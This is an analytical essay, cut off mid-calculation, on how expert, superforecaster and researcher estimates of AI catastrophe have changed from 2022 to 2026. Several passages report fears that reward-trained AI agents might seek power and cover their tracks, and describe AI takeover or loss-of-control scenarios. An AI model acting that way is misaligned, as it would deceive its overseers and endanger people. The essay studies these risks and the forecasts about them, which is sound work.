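From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they could also read another team's arguments. The institute paid for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, it rewarded long-range forecasts by how well people predicted other participants' answers.

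These were the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

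The institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Extreme answers also persisted. On extinction by the end of 2030, at least one superforecaster answered exactly 0% in every stage. The highest first-stage answer from a superforecaster was 21.9%, about 219,000 times the group's median.

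The experts' odds of extinction by 2030 were 200 times the superforecasters' odds. The ratio was smaller for later deadlines, at 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100, but the gap in percentage points was larger, rising from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100.

In comments under the institute's announcement, several participants explained why they thought four months of argument had achieved so little, and their complaints were about the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the team's notes looked hastily written. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread, and wished for calls. A better format might have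 changed more minds.

Some of the disagreement may have little to do with arguments about AI. People who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that they disagree partly about how fragile the world is in general. The experts and superforecasters also came from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that an expert who agrees to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is already unusually open to strange ideas.

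### Eight weeks between two opposed camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's project in the spring of 2023 removed some of these obstacles. It had only 22 participants and one main topic, and it used video calls as well as online discussion. Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk. They were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

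The table applies the measures of extremity and spread to the two camps' median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |
| Mean p(1−p) | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| Mean absolute log-odds | 4.00 | 4.06 |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points and by 8% in log-odds. The sceptics' median rose slightly toward 50%, but the concerned group's median moved away from 50% by more, so together the two medians ended slightly more extreme on both measures.

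Even the small convergence may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of the language model GPT-4. Those three might have made the same revision without talking to a sceptic. The study had no comparison group that read the news for eight weeks without debating.

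Regression to the mean could also have contributed, since the institute picked these people because they disagreed strongly. If it picked them partly based on their opening forecasts, a correlation of 0.92 between repeated answers would be enough to shrink the log-odds gap this much even if nobody changed their mind. If it relied on earlier answers, this explanation is weaker, because regression would already have shown up in the opening forecasts.

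The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to engage with each other's arguments. Participants worked for 25 to 100 hours each, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. A small revision after that much work isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness, because people who had worked on AI risk for years had probably heard most of the sceptics' points before, and a rational person shouldn't update twice on the same argument.

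### What the two camps disagreed about

Both camps, including the sceptics, thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow.

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
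| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The camps nearly agreed on the last question, which covered extinction, the death of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread fairly evenly over the thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

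Forecasts depend on how the outcome is defined. The concerned group gave the 60% question a higher probability than existential catastrophe, presumably because survivors might rebuild, in which case the event would not count as an existential catastrophe. The camps were much closer in odds on the 60% question than on existential catastrophe, but further apart in percentage points (31 points compared with 20).

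According to the institute, four long-run expectations drove much of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated in real systems. This would explain why discussion did so little to narrow the disagreement, since a sceptic who is waiting for a demonstration has no reason to change their forecast until one happens. The institute estimated that even one of the best indicators due by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average.

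The camps may be closer on policy than on probability. Many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts worryingly high, though a reader who sees only 0.12% could easily assume they weren't worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

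### Persuasion over one evening

At the Harvard event of March 2026, the audience heard mainly from one side. The mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, or 0.26 in log-odds. That is close to the 0.29 by which the concerned median fell over eight weeks in 2023, and more than the sceptics' rise of 0.18. (Means and medians aren't strictly comparable, but all three changes are small beside the gap between the camps.)

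The talk moved the audience's average away from both 50% and the average AI researcher's estimate. Kestin and Soares note that the 1,321 researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. A persuasive case for one side can therefore make a group that starts near the middle more extreme, at least in the short term.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes proposed in 2019 that forecasting tournaments make people with strong political views more moderate, because participants have to turn their opinions into probabilities and track their accuracy. But political attitudes are different from probabilities, and someone can come to understand and respect their opponents and still give a probability of 0.12%. This is roughly what happened in 2023, when each camp learned to state the other's case but mostly kept its own numbers.

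### The same panel nine months apart

The longest matched comparison comes from the monthly panel that Murphy and colleagues run. Its early surveys had no questions about catastrophe. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a team member said that the institute tends to study risks in separate projects, with specialists in each risk, but would include some risk questions later.

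The Forecasting Research Institute's first question was about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. The institute asked it in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Forecasters divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. The table, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

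| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages halved from 0.36 to 0.17. But both groups' gaps with the public grew, from 0.32 to 0.64 for superforecasters and from 0.68 to 0.81 for experts.

The experts and superforecasters converged because both moved up the scale and the superforecasters moved faster. In 2025, the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, with 38% choosing it. By 2026, their most common choice was "technology of the century", at 43%. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' larger shift is what we would expect if both groups had seen the same impressive progress and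 the superforecasters, who had expected less from AI, had been more surprised by it.

Most individuals changed little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These large rises and falls nearly balanced. Some of the changes were probably random, but random errors largely cancel in the groups' averages. However, the averages don't measure whether people within each group came to agree more.

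A technology at level 9 or 10 could be wonderful or terrible, so the result also doesn't show that anyone became more afraid. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, who had raised their estimate of AI's impact most, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

One upward revision is consistent with rational updating, but a predictable rise every nine months would not be.

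### Catastrophe forecasts in 2022 and 2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel forecast catastrophe for the first time. As in the tournament, catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, but the shared definition alone doesn't establish that the two sets of medians form a trend.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
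| Expert panel in 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress by 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 probability for 2100 is less than half the 2022 one, but the two came from different experts, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 30 people gave the 2022 forecasts, after half of the tournament's experts had dropped out. The 2026 panel is much larger, and the institute recruited it in a different way.

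The near-term forecasts are also evidence against a general decline in concern. When the tournament ended in 2022, a little over eight years remained until the end of 2030, so a 0.35% chance was about 0.04% a year. In June 2026, only four and a half years remained, so a 0.3% chance was about 0.07% a year. The 2026 experts therefore gave a higher annual risk before 2031 than the 2022 experts did, and a lower one after that. If the 2026 experts expected powerful AI to arrive sooner, that could explain the higher near-term risk but not the large fall in the total.

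The 2026 medians imply a nearly constant risk of between 0.06% and 0.09% a year for the rest of the century. This gives future researchers a baseline. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe and the experts have learned nothing else, their forecast for 2100 should be

(5% − 0.3%) / (1 − 0.3%) = 4.7%.

A much larger change would need another explanation, most obviously the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would raise the risk because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this large to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow.

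In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters had thought mass death from AI far less likely than the experts did. They seem to doubt that a disaster would grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions.

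The superforecasters' own answers from 2022 suggest that they should have become more worried about extinction since then. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AI that can fully replace human labour, or transforms the economy as much, by 2070. During the tournament, superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.38% to at least 1.5% when asked to assume that such an advance would happen by then. Together, these figures imply about a 0.2% chance of extinction if it doesn't.

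By spring 2026, superforecasters were giving answers that implied roughly a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2047, as judged by the panel itself. Putting 40% in place of 13% gives

0.40 × 1.5% + 0.60 × 0.2% = 0.7%,

or almost twice the original forecast. The calculation is rough, because the definitions of advanced AI differ and medians don't combine as neatly as one person's beliefs. But a superforecaster from 2022 who now expects AI much sooner and still says 0.38% should be able to explain what offsets the earlier date. It might be good news about safety, or a new view of how dangerous such AI would be.

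The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. The median expert puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel therefore expects fast progress to bring both larger gains and more danger, and a person who comes to expect fast progress could reasonably become both more hopeful and more frightened.

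### AI researchers and safety leaders

The longest series is the survey of AI researchers, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide their probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The 2016 medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the later ones from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

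| Long-run effect | Median in 2016 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The median probability of the worst outcome was also 5% in 2022. Between 2016 and 2023, the typical researcher came to see an extremely good outcome as less likely and a bad one as somewhat more likely, but gave the worst outcome the same probability.

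Expectations about timing changed far more. In 2022, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047. The equivalent date for the automation of all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

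AI researchers moved their forecast of the technology's arrival 13 years earlier without becoming more afraid of it. These answers can be consistent, because the question about long-run effects assumes that the technology will arrive, so the date matters only to people who think an early arrival would be more dangerous. The 2026 panel thought that it would be more dangerous. The AI researchers may have disagreed, or they may not have connected the two questions, since a busy person filling in a long survey has little reason to check one answer against another.

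The median is also hard to move. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. Nearly 8% of the whole sample could therefore have dropped from 5% or more to below 5% without changing the median. Many people round to 5%, which helps keep the median there.

The share of respondents above a threshold is more informative. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. The mean probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and between 14.4% and 19.4% for the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Some researchers gave much higher probabilities than most, which pulled these means far above the medians of 5% and 10%.

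Many optimists and pessimists also gave some probability to the opposite extreme. About 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. These answers are consistent with real uncertainty, though some respondents may simply have put a small number in every box.

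AI Impacts found that 48.0% of researchers with at least 20 years in their field gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more, about ten percentage points below the figure for all respondents. Citation counts made much less difference. If newcomers make up a growing share of AI researchers, measured concern could rise even if no individual had become more worried.

AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, before a summit on existential security, gave much higher probabilities. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2033.

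The safety leaders' 25% doesn't show whether worried people have stayed just as worried since 2023, when the concerned camp started at 25% and ended at 20%. The leaders were a different group, and their question also counted permanent disempowerment. People who agreed to publish their answers may also differ from those who didn't. The odds were about six times as high in the sample of safety leaders as in the sample of AI researchers, whose median was 5%. In eight weeks of debate, the odds of either camp's median changed by a factor of less than 1.4. A modest change in the mix of respondents could therefore easily outweigh any real change of opinion.

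### Same people or different people

| Study | Same people? | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Yes, with heavy dropout among experts | June to October 2022 | Few changed their minds |
| Two camps of eleven | Yes | Eight weeks in 2023 | Medians slightly closer together, but no closer to 50% |
| Harvard event | Yes, 89 people | One evening in March 2026 | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
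| Expert panel on AI's impact by 2040 | Yes, 264 experts and superforecasters | Nine months, 2025 to 2026 | Experts and superforecasters closer together and higher |
| AI experts in the tournament and the 2026 panel | No | 2022 to 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% to 5% |
| AI researchers | No, a new sample each time | 2016 to 2023 | Median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% |
| AI safety leaders | One date only | February 2026 | Median of 25% |

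The three matched studies of catastrophe lasted four months at most, and the nine-month study covered impact rather than danger. To follow individuals' fears over several years, we have to rely on their public statements.

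## What prominent people have said over the years

Well-known people rarely give a probability of AI catastrophe twice for the same event, period and conditions. The table below has six pairs of statements by four people, but only two of the pairs are comparable. In both, a low probability rose closer to 50%.

Joe Carlsmith published his first figure in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, and revised it in 2022. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. His figures come from *My views on “doom”* (Christiano, 2023), a comment under it, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), a lecture in Toronto, and the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Scott Alexander gave his on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) and *My AI Opinions*.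 Geoffrey Hinton's earlier figure appears in *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Axios quotes his later one from CNN.

| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Comparable? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021: 5%, existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 2022: more than 10%, same event and deadline | Yes | Up, toward 50% |
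| Christiano | September 9, 2026: 4%, irreversible loss of control within a year | November 16, 2026: about 10%, AI takeover within a year | Yes | Up, toward 50% |
| Christiano | 2023: about 50%, takeover by AI that humans build, if nobody tries to avoid it | November 10, 2026: "a coin flip", takeover within three years if labs build as fast as they can | Partly | Same |
| Christiano | April 27, 2023: 22%, AI takeover, no deadline | September 9, 2026: 15%, irreversible loss of control within three years | No | Down |
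| Alexander | March 13, 2023: about 33%, "we die" | 2026: 20%, the first AIs that humans can't stop want to eliminate humanity | No | Down |
| Hinton | April 2024: more than 50%, no deadline | August 12, 2026: 10–20%, p(doom), no deadline | No | Down |

In both comparable pairs, the probability moved toward 50%. Two pairs are far too few to establish a trend. Neither rise is surprising, because a rational forecaster at 5% can have up to a 50% chance of one day reaching 10%, and one at 4% can have up to a 40% chance.

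Of the three comparable pairs, two show a rise and one shows no change. The later number is lower in all three pairs that aren't comparable, so someone who counted all six might conclude that prominent people are becoming less worried.

The table is a small sample, so a person's absence from it means nothing. Some famous forecasters are missing because a single estimate can't show change over time. Axios, for example, gives one figure for Elon Musk, around 20%, and one range for Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%. Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster, was at 35% in Alexander's 2023 list. In November 2026 he wrote that he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, which suggests that his estimate had risen but isn't a probability.

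Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closer to qualifying. Alexander wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "seems to think" the risk is above 90%. Two years later Yudkowsky co-wrote MIRI's *The Problem*, which puts the research leadership's estimate of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The earlier figure is Alexander's impression, and the later one is a group's conditional estimate. We would learn little even from two first-hand statements of "more than 90%", because both would be true if a person moved from 91% to 99.9%, which multiplies the odds by about a hundred.

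### Why Christiano's number rose in autumn 2026

When Christiano joined the board, he gave two main reasons for expecting trouble soon. AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and the resulting feedback loop could produce superintelligence very quickly. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and said the numbers conveyed roughly how big he thought the problem was and didn't come from a precise model.

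Two months later he was more alarmed. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him telling his Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely. On the podcast the next week he said the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

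These reasons mostly concern how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world ten years earlier, apart from the timing. Christiano's other numbers are consistent with this. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, a 10% risk implies at least a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. In 2023 he had put the risk of takeover at 22%, nearly all of it within ten years of powerful AI. His view of how dangerous the technology is may therefore have changed much less than his estimate of the risk in the coming year.

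The difference in dates explains only about 0.3 points of the six-point rise. Both forecasts covered the following year, so the November window ended two months later than the September one. If we spread the risk in his September figures evenly over the first year, and evenly over the two years after that, the one-year forecast in November should have been about 4.3%.

His wording is a bigger problem, because his September figure of 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% on the log-odds scale, where the halfway point is about 3.2%. (In percentage points the halfway point is 5.5%, so 4% is closer to 1%.) Christiano had also warned in 2023 that his answers vary from day to day, usually without new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and he advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. A move from 33% to 66% is 1.37 in log-odds,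 which is larger than the 0.98 between 4% and 10%. The reasons he gave are therefore better evidence that he changed his mind than the numbers are.

Robins (2025), a less famous forecaster, built his estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* from eleven claims he had met in a debate. The sequel a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains the increase. If each figure is the product of eleven probabilities, raising the typical probability from 72% to 85% would be enough to multiply the total by six. Small changes to each probability can therefore produce a large change in p(doom), and readers who see the steps can tell which ones changed.

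People can also have reasons to lower their estimates. Carl Feynman, an AI engineer whom Liron Shapira interviewed about AI risk, lowered his p(doom) after a group of prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence. He compared the attention the issue was getting to the early movement for nuclear disarmament.

### How Alexander's question changed

In March 2023 Alexander put the chance that "we die" at about 33%, but said he went back and forth more than he could justify. In 2026 he gave 20%. A list of p(doom) figures would probably show this as a 13-point fall, away from 50%.

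But the 20% answers a narrower question. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to, assuming that companies keep working on safety as much as they do now. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way. Examples include a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon that kills everyone and a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. The combined probability is

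0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%.

Neither the 20% nor the 44% is directly comparable with the 33%, although the first is more extreme and the second less extreme. "We die" presumably included deaths from a bioweapon or a war, which the 20% leaves out. The 44% includes those deaths, but it also includes futures in which people survive under a terrible government. His 2026 probability for the 2023 question should therefore lie between 20% and 44%. Since 33% is within that range, his view may not have changed.

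Alexander also gives the narrower event a 50% probability if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives require. A hurried reader could quote any of the three numbers as Alexander's p(doom).

Christiano had this trouble in 2023. On a podcast he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover, and also said that the chance of doom might approach 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline. Christiano then published a list of his probabilities, partly because people had misunderstood the podcast:

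| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover at some point | 22% |
| Takeover by AI that humans build directly | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The last figure includes takeover, other causes of mass death, and failures such as a permanent dystopia. Because he gave five numbers on one day, a careless comparison with 2026 could suggest a rise or a fall, depending on which number is used. The 15% he gave for takeover in September 2026 covers only three years, so it doesn't show a fall from the earlier 22%. His probability of a takeover at any time must have been at least 15%, and could have been 22% or 60%.

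Hinton's numbers differ most. *The Problem* quotes both his "more than 50%" from April 2024 and his 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. He may sometimes give his own hunch and sometimes a number that allows for colleagues who worry less. Since neither statement in the table specifies a deadline or a precise event, the drop to 10–20% can't show that he has become less worried.

### Shorter deadlines in autumn 2026

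In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he considered the risk from existing models "low".

Two months later Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a higher probability for a broader event over a much shorter period. Dellinger (2026) quotes him in full in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*. Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. They might be dead, enslaved, or suffering collateral damage from released bioweapons or major wars. The 20% isn't a probability of extinction, because it includes outcomes that people could survive.

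To compare statements with different deadlines, we can convert each into the constant yearly risk that would add up to it.

| Statement | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: 10%, AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 0.5% |
| Hubinger: more than 10%, AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 1.0% |
| Christiano, September: 15%, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 5.3% |
| Christiano, November: about 10%, AI takeover | 1 year | 10% |
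| Shlegeris: about 20%, death, enslavement or severe disruption | 1 year | 20% |

A 10% risk within one year is almost ten times the yearly risk implied by 10% within a decade. If the risk stayed at 10% every year, the total over ten years would be 65%. This conversion shows how much the deadline matters, but we can't use it to rank the speakers by how worried they are, because the events in the table differ.

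Christiano put the risk at about 50% in both 2023 and 2026. He gave no time frame in 2023, but his 2026 estimate covered the next three years and assumed that labs build as fast as they can. A 50% risk over twenty years is 3.4% a year, while 50% over three years is 20.6% a year. If he had roughly twenty years in mind in 2023, the yearly risk implied by his estimates rose sixfold even though the 50% figure stayed the same.

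Someone who gives a short deadline may think the danger will be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, and expect a few terrible years followed by safe ones. Christiano's September figures have the risk rising after the first year. If that year passes without a loss of control and he learns nothing else, he should put the remaining two years at

(15% − 4%) / (1 − 4%) = 11.5%.

In September 2027, that will be a better baseline for judging whether he has changed his mind than either of his original numbers.

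Hubinger's forecast will be harder to track over time because he gave only a lower bound. If he says 20% next year, that could be double his current estimate or half of it. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a lower bound alone is easier to defend, but that readers anchor on the lowest number in the speaker's range.

### Who speaks, when, and who repeats it

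A researcher who says 99.99% is more likely to get into the news for it than one who says 4%. Because of regression to the mean, a list of famous forecasters would therefore probably show some moderation even if nobody changed their mind. Such lists also depend on who is willing to give a number. Alexander conceded that his 2023 list wrongly made Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50%, because he had trouble thinking of others who were famous enough and had publicly given a figure.

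Many of the autumn 2026 statements came when people had a reason to be alarmed. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, whose post about resigning from Anthropic had more than 110 million views according to Axios. Christiano was explaining why he had joined a safety committee. Shlegeris was responding to a forecast just published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, a member of that group, had been reviewing new research on how fast AI was speeding up its own development. We don't know what numbers they would have given at a quieter time. Dellinger adds that some of these researchers work for nonprofits that need to raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though he thinks it would be too cynical to focus only on that.

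Secondhand quotation introduces further errors. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, drew on Dellinger's article but attributed Shlegeris's "maybe 20 percent" to Christiano. He also applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", whereas Christiano had said three years. The next day, 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) repeated the misattribution in Ukrainian. A researcher who relied on either article would conclude that Christiano's estimate of the one-year risk had risen from 4% to 20% in two months, when 20% is twice the figure he actually gave.

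Commentators can also shorten a forecast's time frame when they repeat it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Hubinger and Shlegeris accurately, but then imagines believing in "a 10-50% chance of human extinction next year". Hubinger's figure was for a decade, and Shlegeris's covered far more than extinction. Wennerberg's main complaint is that both men sound too calm for people who believe what they say. Tone is weak evidence of whether they believe it, since someone who has worked on a danger for years may discuss it calmly.

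The most serious gap is that no sceptic has a comparable pair of estimates, so the record can't show whether sceptics are moving toward 50%, toward zero or not at all. Both comparable pairs come from people who study AI risk professionally and were already worried enough to publish a number. Yann LeCun's comparison of AI doom with nuclear holocaust wouldn't fill this gap even if he repeated it every year, because he could keep saying that AI doom is far less likely while his estimates of both dangers rose or fell together.

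## Track records on questions already decided

Few sceptics have made comparable public statements over the years, but many gave probabilities for nearer-term events in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Some of those questions now have answers. If one side had clearly done better, the other would have a reason to move toward that side's views.

### The 2022 tournament three years on

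By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

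The two groups differed more on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three of the results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing AI systems.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
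| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave the four results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

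Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Looking at only one field could therefore lead someone to conclude that specialists forecast better than generalists, or that they overestimate progress in their own field.

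Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Track records on rare events can mislead, because a "no change" rule would give AI catastrophe a probability of zero every year and have a perfect score until the year it happened.

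The institute also sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, 38 questions give only a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero. If luck accounted for half the variance in the accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.21. The tournament may therefore have missed a modest link, but for now neither sceptics nor pessimists can cite these scores as a reason to trust their estimates for 2100.

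### How strongly the AI results favour the experts

If the three benchmark results were independent, the probability of all three would be the product of the separate probabilities. That is

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 = 2.33%

for the experts and

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.135%

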